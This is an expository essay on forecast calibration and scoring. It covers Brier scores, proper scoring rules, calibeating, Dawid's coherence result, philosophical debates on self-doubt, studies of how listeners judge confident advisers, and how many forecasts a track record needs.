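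Discrimination can also look high just because the groups are too small. If a forecaster never states the same number twice, every group contains one day and is either entirely wet or entirely dry. The formula then gives her the highest possible discrimination, even if she chose her numbers at random. This is the same problem as with Smith and the maple tree, and the remedy is again to use groups big enough to have a meaningful frequency. If a group mixes slightly different forecasts, such as everything from 70% to 80%, the formula holds only approximately.

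### What calibration is good for

Carl's Brier score is better than Anna's, but he isn't the better guide for everybody. Foster and Hart imagine a traveller who lands in a new city and hears a forecast of rain. If she knows that the forecasts there are calibrated, she can follow a simple rule, such as unpacking her umbrella whenever the forecast chance of rain is above 70%. A more cautious traveller can use 20%. Neither needs to know anything else about the local forecasters.

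Suppose that carrying an umbrella is 1 unit of trouble for a traveller and getting soaked is 10. She should carry it whenever the chance of rain is above 10%. If she follows Anna's or Ben's forecasts, she carries it every day and has 100 units of trouble over the hundred days. If she follows Carl's, she leaves it at home on his 80 "dry" days, gets soaked on 12 of them, and has 140 units. A traveller for whom getting soaked is only 5 units of trouble should carry the umbrella when the chance is above 20%. She has 100 units with Anna and 80 with either Ben or Carl, so Carl's overconfidence does her no harm.

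People can learn to correct for a badly calibrated forecast if its errors are consistent. Foster and Hart describe a large online retailer whose buyers had learned to order more than its old forecasting model suggested. The company then brought in a calibrated and much more accurate model, and lost money until the buyers stopped ordering extra.

### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

Carl might be exaggerating on purpose to impress people, but the Brier score gives him no reason to. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is $q$ and announces $p$. By her own lights, the score she should expect is:

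$$\begin{aligned}
\text{expected score} &= q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 \\
&= p^2 - 2pq + q \\
&= (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)
\end{aligned}$$

Her forecast doesn't affect $q(1-q)$, and $(p-q)^2$ is smallest when $p = q$, so she does best by saying what she believes. If she believes the probability is 70%, she expects to score 0.21 by saying 70%, 0.25 by saying 90% and 0.30 by saying 100%. A rule with this property is called a *proper scoring rule*.

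Some reasonable-looking scoring rules lack this property. Suppose the penalty were the gap between forecast and outcome, without the squaring. Someone who believes 70% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7) and only 0.30 for saying 100%. An organisation that scored its analysts this way would teach them to overstate their confidence, as Carl does.

A proper rule rewards forecasters for reporting their beliefs, but it can't make those beliefs accurate. The $q$ in the proof is whatever probability the forecaster believes, and Carl may sincerely believe that rain is impossible.

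### How well calibrated people are

Psychologists' standard example of good calibration is the weather forecasters whom Murphy and Robert Winkler studied in a 1977 paper. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) gives these forecasters' average Brier score as 0.13 for the chance of rain or snow the next day. Weather forecasters are well placed to learn calibration because they make the same kind of forecast repeatedly and find out the next day whether they were right.

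Moore and colleagues tested whether people could be equally well calibrated about world politics, using three years of data from the Good Judgment Project, with 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people on 344 questions. IARPA had picked the questions to be difficult, and avoided events that looked less than 10% or more than 90% likely. The forecasters were volunteers who received a small payment. Most had a postgraduate degree and spent several hours a week on the questions. The analysis left out the project's superforecasters, so good results can't be due to them.

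For each forecast, the researchers measured a person's confidence as the probability the person gave to the outcome they considered most likely. They checked how often those outcomes occurred. Measured this way, Ben and Carl would both be right on 86 days out of 100. Ben's average confidence would be 86% and Carl's 100%, so Carl would be overconfident by 14 percentage points.

The project's forecasters were 65.4% confident on average and right 63.3% of the time, so they were overconfident by 2.1 percentage points. Moore and colleagues cite a review of earlier research, most of it not about forecasting, that found average overconfidence of 9 points. They report that Tetlock's experts were overconfident by 12 points, and by more than 20 on long-term forecasts in their own fields.

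The researchers had also randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams of about 15, and to receive an hour of training or none. The training taught people to think in probabilities, ask how often similar things had happened before, and beware of overconfidence.

| Condition | Average confidence | Right | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
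| Alone, with training | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, with training | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

(Because of rounding, the last column can differ by 0.1 from the difference between the other two.)

Among people who worked alone, one hour of training halved overconfidence, mainly by lowering their confidence. The benefit lasted for the whole forecasting year. Teamwork mainly made people right more often. Even people with neither training nor a team were much better calibrated than earlier research would suggest, and the reason isn't clear from the study. The regular feedback they got is a natural explanation. But if feedback were improving their calibration, one might expect people with three years of experience to be better calibrated than people with one, and they weren't. People who rated themselves as experts on a question weren't noticeably better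 calibrated on it either.

The forecasters did worst when they were certain. In 7.8% of forecasts, they gave an outcome a 100% chance, and it happened 84% of the time. Outcomes they gave a 95% chance happened more often, 90% of the time. Extreme forecasts made soon after a question opened were especially poor. Treated as yes-or-no forecasts, the certain ones would have an average Brier score of 0.16. The forecasters could have scored about 0.13 by saying 84% instead.

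Moore and colleagues argue that their forecasters rival the meteorologists, citing average Brier scores of 0.14 in the last week before a question closed and 0.10 on the last day. This comparison is weak evidence about calibration. Murphy's formula shows that two forecasters can have the same Brier score but very different amounts of miscalibration, and rain may be easier or harder to predict than the tournament's questions, such as whether Cardinal Turkson would be the next pope. Moore and colleagues also don't specify whether their scores run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 2. The calibration curves are much better evidence. They stay close to the diagonal until confidence gets near 100%, and the forecasters used the whole range of probabilities, so they weren't all doing what Anna does.

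### Passing the test without knowing anything

Anna can pass a calibration test because she knows one fact, the base rate of rain, but she could pass without knowing even that. In *Asymptotic Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (1998) treat forecasting as a game against Nature, in which Nature chooses what happens and the forecaster chooses a method of predicting it.

If the forecaster's method always gives one definite number, Nature can make her badly calibrated by making it rain exactly when she forecasts less than 50%. It then rains every time she says 40% and never when she says 60%, so every number she uses is wrong by at least 50 percentage points. Knowing Nature's rule wouldn't help her, because any number she announces leads to weather that makes it wrong.

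Something similar can happen in politics. Suppose the minister sends an envoy to the neighbouring state whenever an adviser puts the chance of a border closure at 50% or more. If the envoy always keeps the border open, and the border always closes when no envoy goes, the adviser's forecasts will be terrible however well he understands the situation.

The forecaster can avoid this problem by randomising. Each day she sets the odds of announcing each possible forecast, then draws one at random using those odds. An adversary who chooses the weather may know her method and her odds, but must choose before the draw. Foster and Vohra proved that she can then bring her stated probabilities as close as she likes to the actual frequencies, on any sequence of wet and dry days, without knowing anything about the weather.

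Hart (2022) recalls in *Calibrated Forecasts* that several journals rejected the paper without review because the result "cannot be true". The paper first appeared as a technical report in 1991 and took seven years to get published.

Hart had found a short proof in 1995. In it, a rainmaker controls the weather. If the forecaster knew his plan, including the odds of any dice he rolls, she could announce each day the chance of rain under the plan, rounded to the nearest 10%, and over enough days the frequencies would match. So she has a good reply to every plan. In general, this doesn't guarantee that she has one strategy that works against every plan. But the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, covers games in which the players have finitely many strategies and can randomise. It implies that if a player has a good reply to each of her opponent's strategies, she also has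 a single randomised strategy that does just as well against all of them.

The proof also shows that after $N^3$ days she can guarantee an expected calibration error (the average gap between her forecasts and the frequencies) of at most $1/N$. She therefore needs a thousand days to guarantee an expected error of at most 10 percentage points, and a million days to guarantee at most 1 percentage point.

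### How the trick works

Hart's argument shows that the strategy exists without constructing it. Foster and Hart describe one simple enough to carry out by hand. For each number the forecaster uses, she tracks how many more wet days there have been than that number implied.

Suppose she has said 40% on 20 days and it rained on 11 of them, three more than the expected eight. She has also said 50% on 20 days and it rained on nine, one fewer than the expected ten. For tomorrow, she chooses between the two forecasts at random, saying 40% with probability 1/4 and 50% with probability 3/4. Each forecast's chance of being chosen is inversely proportional to the size of its past error.

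If it rains, saying 40% makes an error that was already too wet even worse, but saying 50% repairs an error that was too dry. If it stays dry, saying 40% repairs and saying 50% harms. To see how nearly these effects cancel, multiply each past error by the new error that would be added to it. (Adding a small amount to an error changes its square by about twice this product.) On average the result is:

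$$\begin{aligned}
\text{rain:}\quad & \tfrac14 \times 3 \times 0.6 \;-\; \tfrac34 \times 1 \times 0.5 = 0.075 \\
\text{no rain:}\quad & -\tfrac14 \times 3 \times 0.4 \;+\; \tfrac34 \times 1 \times 0.5 = 0.075
\end{aligned}$$

The expected damage is tiny and is the same whether or not it rains, so Nature gains nothing by choosing the weather. A finer scale, with 40% and 41% in place of 40% and 50%, makes the damage smaller still. If the forecaster had simply said 40%, Nature could have made it rain and done damage of 3 × 0.6 = 1.8.

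She can always find a suitable pair of neighbouring numbers, or a number with no error. Days on which she said 0% can't turn out drier than forecast, and days on which she said 100% can't turn out wetter, so somewhere in between, the results must switch from wetter than forecast to drier. Over time, her errors become small compared with the number of days, and her calibration curve settles near the diagonal.

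Foster and Hart suggest calling this "backcasting", because the forecaster is tidying up her past record and makes no attempt to predict rain. Forecasters can game other tests too. *Any Inspection is Manipulable* reports that a forecaster who knows the tests in advance can pass all of them, even if there are infinitely many, whatever the weather. *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) concludes that calibration alone can't distinguish expertise from a procedure that contains no information.

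Foster and Hart also suggest that we shouldn't be surprised to find well-calibrated superforecasters and betting sites, since calibration is so easy to achieve. They don't claim that anyone uses their method consciously, but they think it would be interesting to check whether these forecasters' later errors tend to offset their earlier ones. This seems a fair warning about calibration curves, but it doesn't explain away the Good Judgment Project's results. The project's forecasters were right more often on the questions where they were more confident, which the backcasting method doesn't guarantee.

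### Calibeating

Foster and Hart conclude in *Calibeating* (2022) that we should test experts by their Brier scores and not by calibration alone. They see forecasting as two jobs, sorting days into groups and giving each group the right probability. Expertise shows in the sorting. Where rain usually lasts exactly two days, for example, a forecaster who has noticed the pattern can separate days after a first wet day, which are probably wet, from days after a second, which are probably dry, while one who hasn't noticed it will put both in the same group.

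Calibration is easier to fix than discrimination. The record of the hundred days shows that Carl's 100% should have been 90% and his 0% should have been 15%. With those corrections, his forecasts match Ben's. His score falls from 0.14 to 0.12, and the difference of 0.02 is the amount of his miscalibration. He loses none of his knowledge, because the days stay in the same groups. Anna's forecasts can't be improved this way, because any number that replaced her 30% would still be the same every day.

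Someone deciding about tomorrow can't use corrections that require hindsight, but Foster and Hart's main result is that one can do almost as well by correcting each forecast as it is made. Whenever Carl announces a probability of rain, their method replaces it with the frequency of rain on the earlier days when he announced that number. If he has said 0% forty times and it rained on six of those days, his next 0% becomes 15%. They prove that in the long run this beats Carl's Brier score by at least the amount of his miscalibration, hence the name *calibeating*. The method needs only Carl's record and works on any sequence of weather and forecasts, provided that he keeps to a limited set of numbers.

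But the long run can be long. If the original forecaster uses $m$ different numbers, the corrected score after $t$ days may fall short of the target by up to:

$$\frac{m(\ln t + 1)}{t}$$

For Carl, who uses two numbers, this figure is 0.11 after a hundred days and 0.002 after ten thousand. His miscalibration is only 0.02, so the guarantee doesn't ensure any improvement until he has been forecasting for about two years. This is a worst case, and in ordinary weather the corrections would probably start to help sooner.

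The corrected forecasts aren't necessarily calibrated. Foster and Hart give a more complicated method, again using randomisation, that guarantees both calibration and calibeating.

If a minister has a long record of forecasts from an adviser who is always too sure of himself, she can correct for his overconfidence. He can then be more useful to her than a perfectly calibrated colleague who only ever states the base rate.

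### When the scoring rule changes

These results all use the Brier score, which is one of many proper scoring rules. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, point out that every decision under uncertainty creates its own scoring rule, in which a forecast's score is the loss to someone who acts on it. For the traveller who loses 10 units by getting soaked, Carl's miscalibration added 40 units of loss, because she lost 140 and would have lost 100 if she had known what his numbers meant. She would have little reason to care about calibration and calibeating if they worked only for the Brier score.

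Foster and Hart therefore ask which guarantees carry over to every proper rule with a limit on its penalties. This excludes the popular logarithmic rule, which gives an infinite penalty to someone who puts 0% on an event that happens. The calibration guarantee carries over because miscalibration under any of these rules is at most a fixed multiple of the square root of miscalibration under the Brier score, so it shrinks to zero when the Brier figure does. People who take calibrated forecasts at face value will then have no reason in the long run to wish they had read the numbers differently, whatever they stand to gain or lose from their decisions.

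A forecaster who calibeats another under the Brier score may not do so under a different proper scoring rule. Foster and Hart's counterexample has ten days, of which five are wet. One forecaster, whom we can call Dina, says 20% on the first five days, one of which is wet, and 80% on the last five, four of which are wet. Her rival Emil is certain on four days, and right each time, but says 50% on the other six, three of which are wet. Both are perfectly calibrated. Emil has the better Brier score, 0.15 to Dina's 0.16, so he calibeats her. Under the spherical rule, which is also proper, Dina does slightly better, with a penalty of 0.1754 to Emil's 0.1757.

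The difference is clearer for someone who only needs a yes or no each day. They would be wrong on two days out of ten if they relied on Dina and on three if they relied on Emil, because they can only guess on his 50% days. Someone who gains a lot from being completely certain now and then would prefer Emil.

The simple method of replacing each of Carl's numbers with a running average has a more limited guarantee. It works for every rule under which a small change in the forecast changes the penalty only slightly, but it can fail badly for rules with a sharp cut-off. Suppose that dry and wet days alternate, starting with a dry one, and that Carl gives the same forecast every day. If the running average starts at 50%, it will be 50% before each dry day and slightly below 50% before each wet one. A user who expects rain whenever the forecast is at least 50% will be wrong every day, whereas he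 would have been right half the time if he had always expected rain.

Foster and Hart show that a stricter requirement, *complete calibeating*, does carry over to all the rules they consider. It requires the new forecasts to be calibrated within every combination of the old forecaster's number and the new one. Emil fails this test against Dina, because it never rained on the three days when she said 20% and he said 50%. Someone who saw both forecasts and knew what each combination meant could have been right on all ten days. One way to meet the requirement is to run a separate calibration procedure for each number the original forecaster uses. In the long run, a person who has the resulting forecasts loses nothing by ignoring the original forecaster.

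## Knowing one's own reliability and being believed by others

An outsider who has Carl's record can correct his overconfident rain forecasts. It is less clear that Carl can correct them himself, even though he can read the same record. The statistician A. P. Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that if a forecaster's probabilities are consistent with one another, he must be certain that he will turn out to be well calibrated, however bad his record looks so far.

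### Why a consistent forecaster can't doubt himself

Dawid's forecaster is *coherent*, which means that no set of bets he considers fair is sure to lose him money. Every evening he learns that day's weather and then forecasts the next day's.

Suppose he also names a temperature each evening, and thinks the next day's high is equally likely to be above or below it. After 100 days, the high has been above his figure 80 times. Anyone else would conclude that he guesses too low. But he knew the earlier results when he chose each figure, and he still thought the chances were even. By his own probabilities, the 100 results were like independent tosses of a fair coin, and he has seen a fluke with a chance of less than one in a billion. He must still say that tomorrow's high has a 50% chance of being above his next figure.

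The theorem covers any group of days chosen using only what the forecaster knows the evening before each one, such as all the days to which he gives about a 30% chance of rain, or all the days that follow a wet one. If the group is infinite, he must give a probability of 1 that the frequency of rain in it will approach his average forecast for those days.

The proof depends on the gap between each outcome (1 or 0) and his forecast. He expects this gap to be zero on average, or he would have made a different forecast. The gaps therefore add up like winnings from a series of fair bets, whose average tends towards zero as the number of bets grows. By his own probabilities, the average gap over $n$ days has a standard deviation of at most $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, which is 5 percentage points after a hundred days and half a point after ten thousand.

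All this concerns what the forecaster expects, which may differ from what happens. In a comment published with the paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane pointed out that someone who is sure it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day is coherent. *Failure of Calibration is Typical* (2013) proves that any forecasting system is miscalibrated on most possible sequences of outcomes, in a topological sense of "most".

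Suppose it has rained on only 20% of the days when a forecaster said 30%. Dawid shows that a coherent forecaster can't correct his next 30% to 20%, though doing so seems sensible. He already knew about those days when he arrived at the 30%, so he would be giving the same event two probabilities on the same evidence.

Dawid wondered whether a forecaster could avoid the problem by having probabilities that already took his record into account and could never be miscalibrated. Oakes (1985) proved in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that he couldn't. Foster and Vohra's forecaster can avoid miscalibration by randomising her forecasts, but a forecaster who must announce what he believes can't do that.

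The problem depends on feedback. Someone who answers a hundred quiz questions before seeing any of the correct answers can coherently suspect that he is overconfident about all his guesses, because he made every one.

Dawid concluded that a forecaster should treat his own probabilities like a computer program for medical diagnosis, which doctors use while it seems to work and change when its predictions clash with the facts. He admitted that this is incoherent and not guaranteed to improve the forecasts. Kadane was less worried, because Dawid's forecaster has to list in advance everything he might learn and how he would respond to it, which no real person could do. Real people can therefore notice that they are miscalibrated. To do so, they need a record of their forecasts and the outcomes, because asking themselves again how sure they feel only consults the same probabilities. They also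 have to be willing to change their probabilities when the record contradicts them.

### The pilot who may lack oxygen

Philosophers disagree about how much people should lower their confidence in a conclusion when they have evidence that their own reasoning is unreliable. Schoenfield (2015), in *A Dilemma for Calibrationism*, discusses a case she credits to Adam Elga. A pilot flying to Hawaii works out from her instruments that she has enough fuel to get there. Ground control then warns her that at her altitude she may be suffering from hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that impairs reasoning, and that pilots who do this calculation at that height get it right only 50% of the time. Suppose her calculation was correct and the instrument readings leave no doubt for anyone reasoning clearly. Should she be almost certain that she has enough fuel, or only 50% confident?

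A pilot calculates that she has enough fuel, but is warned that pilots like her are right only half the time. Many people feel that she should be 50% confident. *Calibrationism* explains this by holding that your confidence in a conclusion should equal the reliability you can reasonably expect of yourself, and that you have to work out that reliability without using the reasoning in doubt. Without this last condition, the pilot could accept the warning and still ignore it, arguing that her calculation shows there is enough fuel, so this must be one of the times when she is right.

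White (2009), in *On treating oneself and others as thermometers*, asks whether we should treat our own beliefs as we often treat other people's, like readings from a more or less accurate thermometer. If a thermometer that is right half the time reads 53 degrees, and we have nothing else to go on, we should be 50% confident that it is 53 degrees. It would be silly to argue that the thermometer must be right this time because it reads 53 degrees and it is 53 degrees, yet the cocky pilot argues in the same way.

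The words "nothing else to go on" matter because the pilot should end up 50% confident only if she started at 50%. Suppose that 90 out of 100 planes in her position have enough fuel, and that hypoxic pilots get the calculation right half the time whether they have enough or not. Then 45 of the 90 pilots with enough fuel will conclude that they have enough, and so will 5 of the 10 without. Of the 50 who reach that conclusion, 45 are right, so a pilot who knows all this should be 90% confident that she has enough fuel. Her calculation is no better than a coin toss, so it should leave her as confident as she was before she did it.

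The pilot may also doubt the warning. Roush (2017), in *Bayesian Re-Calibration*, derives a rule for adjusting one's confidence when the evidence about one's own reliability is uncertain, and applies it to her case.

White points out an uncomfortable consequence of the comparison. If I am just one thermometer among others, it seems I can't trust my own view over yours without independent reason to think I am more likely to be right. The minister's two advisers would each have to stop favouring a forecast just because it was their own. White suggests the situation may not be quite as bad as it seems.

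### Is calibrationism too easy to satisfy?

A hypothetical pilot with an excellent record is flying at a safe altitude when she misplaces a decimal point and wrongly concludes that she has enough fuel. Leaving this calculation aside, she can reasonably expect to be right 99% of the time. Under calibrationism, she should therefore be 99% confident in her conclusion, despite the arithmetic error. Schoenfield objects that this makes rationality too easy to achieve, because people can reason terribly and still count as rational as long as their confidence matches their expected reliability.

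In *Respecting All The Evidence*, Paulina Sliwa and Sophie Horowitz defend a version that avoids this problem. Their principle, Evidential Calibration, applies the reliability figure to the answer that the evidence supports, whatever answer the person reached. Suppose that hypoxic pilots are right 60% of the time, and that a pilot concludes she has enough fuel when her instruments show that she doesn't. Under simple calibrationism, she should be 60% confident that she has enough, whereas under Evidential Calibration she should be 60% confident that she doesn't.

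This restores the difference between good and bad reasoning, but it is an odd instruction to give someone who has just reached the opposite conclusion. A defender can reply that the principle describes what her evidence supports, and doesn't imply that she could sensibly reach that conclusion from a botched calculation. Even so, the 60% measures how often pilots' own answers are right, and it is hard to see why it should apply to an answer this pilot didn't give. White asks why evidence that is good enough to determine which answer to favour shouldn't also determine how strongly to favour it.

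Schoenfield also describes a parent who is 80% confident that his child will win a dance competition, and then learns that his confidence in his children has always been 20 points too high. He should drop to 60%. But a principle similar to Evidential Calibration seems to let him reason that the evidence must support 60%, and that he should therefore drop 20 points below that, to 40%.

Other philosophers hold the "Right Reasons" view, which Thomas Kelly put forward in 2005. On this view, the pilot's confidence should be whatever her evidence about the fuel supports, so if her calculation was correct, she should stay confident. Those who reject calibrationism point out that the warning about hypoxia doesn't favour either answer, while the instruments favour "enough fuel". The two together still favour "enough fuel", so it seems strange for her to end up at exactly 50%. On a more moderate view,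 which Kelly defended in 2010, she might have to lower her confidence, but not all the way to 50%.

The obvious objection to Right Reasons is that it is useless to the pilot, because it requires her to follow the evidence correctly just when she has reason to think she can't. A supporter can reply that Evidential Calibration has the same defect, since she would need to know what the evidence supports to follow that view too. It also isn't clear that a true account of what evidence supports must be usable by a confused person.

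Schoenfield's solution is to separate two questions. An onlooker who can read the instruments may ask which belief the pilot's evidence supports, and Right Reasons may be a good answer to that. The pilot has to decide what to think next. Simple calibrationism is a good answer to her question, because she can follow it by adjusting the result of her calculation for how reliable she is. This seems right, and it also suits the minister, who can't read the instruments either and has to treat the advisers as thermometers. The pilot can turn back without settling the dispute, because even a 10% chance of running out of fuel over the Pacific is too great a risk to take for a holiday.

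### Can people learn how reliable they are?

Most people have to learn how reliable they are from experience, and experience alone doesn't always teach it. In *Insightful or Wishful* (2010), lawyers predicted whether they would achieve their goals in their cases. They were overconfident overall, and those with more years of practice were no better calibrated. Women were slightly better calibrated than men.

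One explanation of overconfidence is that people look mainly for evidence that supports the answer they already prefer. *Reasons for Confidence* suggested that people would be better calibrated if they had to write down the relevant evidence first, and tested this on general-knowledge questions. Some of the lawyers did a similar exercise, listing reasons why they might not achieve their goals, but they were no better calibrated than the others.

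Baranski and Petrusic asked people to make visual comparisons and say how confident they were in each answer. People were overconfident about difficult comparisons and underconfident about easy ones. Telling them after each difficult comparison whether they were right improved their discrimination but had no effect on their calibration.

Moore and colleagues found that an hour of training in the Good Judgment Project reduced overconfidence for a whole forecasting year. But the trained forecasters kept making forecasts and seeing the results all year, so we can't tell how long the effect would last in someone who took the course and then stopped forecasting. The training mainly made people less confident, which suits someone who is too confident across the board. A lawyer who is too sure of her weak cases and not sure enough of her strong ones would need different training.

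### When a confident witness makes a mistake

Someone who has learned to say 70% when she is 70% sure may still lose an argument to someone who says he is certain. Psychologists have tested whether listeners prefer confident or well-calibrated speakers, often using courtroom witnesses.

In a 2007 study by Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues, 48 students read one of four versions of a trial transcript about a theft on a university campus. Jarrett (2007), in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*, reports that students found a witness more credible when he was absolutely sure of his testimony than when he admitted uncertainty. But in two of the versions the witness placed the thief's departure an hour and a half too early, and students who read these found the confident witness less credible than the uncertain one. Students were as likely to return a guilty verdict when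 an uncertain prosecution witness made this mistake as when a confident one made none.

With four versions and 48 students, each version had only about 12 readers. A second experiment, with 103 people, found the same reversal. Participants read conflicting accounts of a car accident from a confident witness and an uncertain one, and at first believed the confident one. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, participants found the uncertain witness more credible.

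*Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007) offers the explanation that people judge how well a witness's confidence matches her accuracy. In a follow-up with two more experiments on opposing witnesses, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney argue that listeners treat confidence as a sign of accuracy until they learn otherwise. Once they can see when a witness was confident and when she was right, they stop relying on either alone. On this account, believing confident speakers isn't foolish, because confidence often goes with knowledge and a listener who knows nothing else about two witnesses has little better to go on.

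*Own and others' confidence in social information use* concludes that trusting confident people may be reasonable when they share the listener's goals, as members of a hiring committee do, but that it leaves the listener exposed to people who fake confidence to sell something. *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* notes that a person who knows the answer to a factual problem can sometimes convince others with arguments, without sounding sure, and expects confidence to matter most where people struggle to explain their reasons.

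### What happens when errors are hard to see

In Tenney's experiments, the witnesses' mistakes were easy to see. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tested what happens when mistakes aren't easy to see. Their participants, nearly all students, guessed people's weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders, and could win money for accuracy. After each guess, they received an estimate from an adviser who had supposedly seen a full-length photograph, and could then change their guess.

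The researchers had invented the advisers. Some claimed to be about 95% confident on average and others about 30%, and each was either right about all the first five photographs or wrong about all five. In the first study, 184 people saw the true weight after each of these photographs and later rated their adviser's credibility on a five-point scale. Among advisers who had been right, confident ones scored 4.00 and unconfident ones 3.67. Among those who had been wrong, confident ones scored 2.23 and unconfident ones 2.84. Confidence therefore helped the accurate advisers less than it hurt the inaccurate ones.

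A second study, with 377 people, varied how easily they could find out whether the adviser had been right. Some were told after every photograph, some were never told, and some could give up one of the lottery tickets they were playing for to find out. The table shows how far people moved from their own guess towards the adviser's, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way).

| Information about the adviser's accuracy | Confident adviser | Unconfident adviser |
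|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Available for a lottery ticket | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |

The difference in the top row is small enough to be due to chance. When the information was free, people followed accurate advisers much more than inaccurate ones (0.82 against 0.53), however confident the advisers were. When no information was available, people couldn't tell which advisers were accurate, and they followed the confident ones almost completely.

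The people who could pay for the information were in the position most like ordinary life, and only 44% of them ever bought any. Of those with a confident adviser, 35% bought information at least once, compared with 53% of those with an unconfident one. An overconfident adviser therefore gains in two ways, because people believe him more when they haven't checked, and his confidence makes them less likely to check. Among people who never paid, confident advisers moved them 0.83 of the way and unconfident ones 0.42. Among those who did pay, confidence made no difference. But people chose whether to pay, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

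A calibrated adviser can still lose trust through the way they express doubt. Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons (2018) found in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* that people thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of those who gave a probability or a range of outcomes. An adviser who says "there is a 70% chance, and I have looked into it carefully" sounds confident without claiming to know what will happen.

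Even when people can see an adviser's errors, they don't make full use of that information. Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, had 89 people judge which way a cloud of dots was moving, with advice from seven computer-generated advisers. One adviser, for example, was 20 percentage points more accurate than the participant, and another was equally accurate but 20 points more confident. People worked with each adviser for 54 rounds and saw the right answer after each round. They adapted to the different advisers, and the advice generally made them more accurate. But they gave too much weight to their own judgement and missed much of the accuracy they could have gained, especially with the better advisers. Describing each adviser's strengths and weaknesses in advance didn't fix this.

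The overconfidence in the photograph experiments was also much easier to spot than ordinary overconfidence. A well-calibrated adviser who is 95% confident would be wrong five times in a row about once in three million attempts. Tetlock's experts were right about 70% of the time when they were 90% confident, which is a serious fault but much less obvious. If such an expert makes five forecasts at 90%, the chance that exactly four come true is 36%, compared with 33% for a perfectly calibrated forecaster. A listener who sees four hits and a miss therefore learns almost nothing about which of the two she is listening to.

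## How a track record separates skill from luck

A listener can't tell from five forecasts whether an adviser is well calibrated, but she often can from several hundred, if they are his full *track record*, including the misses. The number she needs depends on how much better he is than whoever she compares him with, and on how she heard of him.

### What makes a list of forecasts a track record

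The forecaster has to state each forecast before anyone knows the outcome. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes the "gold standard" for testing AI systems as running them on unresolved questions, waiting for the answers, then scoring the predictions.

Outsiders may also want proof that nobody changed the forecasts after making them. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes a public contest for AI agents that provides it. Before the deadline, each agent publishes a code computed from its forecasts and a secret number. After the deadline, it publishes the forecasts and the number, and anyone can check that they produce the same code. Nobody can read the forecasts from the code alone, so rivals can't copy them.

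The forecasts also have to be clear enough to score, and the list has to include all of them. They have to be compared with a *reference forecast*, a simple one that a skilled forecaster should beat, such as the base rate that the clerk always gave. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) analyses 123 events from the second year of the Good Judgment Project. Of these, 23 happened, so a forecaster who always said 19% would have scored about 0.15. Other forecasters' scores on the same questions, or a betting market's prices, are usually harder to beat.

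### How many questions it takes

Suppose every event in a long series has a true probability of 70%. X says 70% each time and Y says 60%. X's forecasts are as good as anyone's could be, and Y's are slightly too low.

When an event happens, X scores 0.09 and Y scores 0.16, so X does better by 0.07. When it doesn't happen, X scores 0.49 and Y scores 0.36, so X does worse by 0.13. X's advantage per question therefore has this average and standard deviation:

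$$\begin{aligned}
\text{average} &= 0.7 \times 0.07 - 0.3 \times 0.13 = 0.01 \\
\text{standard deviation} &= (0.07 + 0.13) \times \sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3} \approx 0.092
\end{aligned}$$

On a single question, luck matters about nine times as much as skill. X scores better overall only if more than 65% of the events happen, because 65% is halfway between the two forecasts. Y has a 35% chance of having the better score after ten questions, and still has about a 12% chance after a hundred.

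If the questions are independent, the standard error of X's average advantage over $n$ questions is $0.092/\sqrt{n}$. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which would happen by luck only 5% of the time if the two forecasters were equally good. X's expected advantage of 0.01 reaches that threshold at:

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.092}{0.01}\right)^2 \approx 320$$

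But the advantage X achieves will be below the expected one about half the time, so 320 questions give only a 50% chance of detecting the difference. An 80% chance requires replacing 1.96 with 2.80, which raises the number of questions to about 660. An adviser who made two scoreable forecasts a week would need more than six years to make that many.

Larger differences show up much sooner. The table keeps X at 70% and changes Y.

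| Y's forecast | X's average advantage | Questions for an 80% chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.0025 | 2,640 |
| 60% | 0.01 | 660 |
| 50% | 0.04 | 165 |
| 30% | 0.16 | 41 |

Halving the distance between two forecasts quadruples the number of questions needed to tell which forecaster is better. The minister needs relatively few because her advisers were far apart, at 80% and 30%. If they always disagreed by that much and one of them always gave exactly the right probability, about 20 questions would probably show which one.

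These figures assume that X and Y answer the same questions. If they answered different ones, the luck in their scores would no longer be correlated, and each would need to answer about 3,300 questions instead of 660. This is a strong reason to distrust comparisons between people who have never forecast the same events, even when both have long records.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov derive a general formula for comparing a forecaster with a market. If the market's price is $b$, the forecaster says $p$ and the true probability is $q$, the variance of the difference between their scores on one question is:

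$$4q(1-q)(b-p)^2$$

With X and Y's numbers, this is 0.0084, and its square root is the 0.092 above. A forecaster who departs further from the market is more exposed to luck, good and bad. One who repeats the market's price is not exposed to luck, but nobody can judge her skill from her record.

They calculate that a forecaster whose average score is 0.05 better than the market's needs 56 questions for an 80% chance of showing it. One who is 0.02 better needs about 350, and one who is 0.01 better needs 1,392. X was also 0.01 better than Y, but would need only about 520 questions with the slightly easier test used in these calculations. The forecaster competing against the market needs more because the calculation assumes forecasts that differ from the market price by 15 percentage points, so the score difference varies more from question to question than X's does, for the same average advantage.

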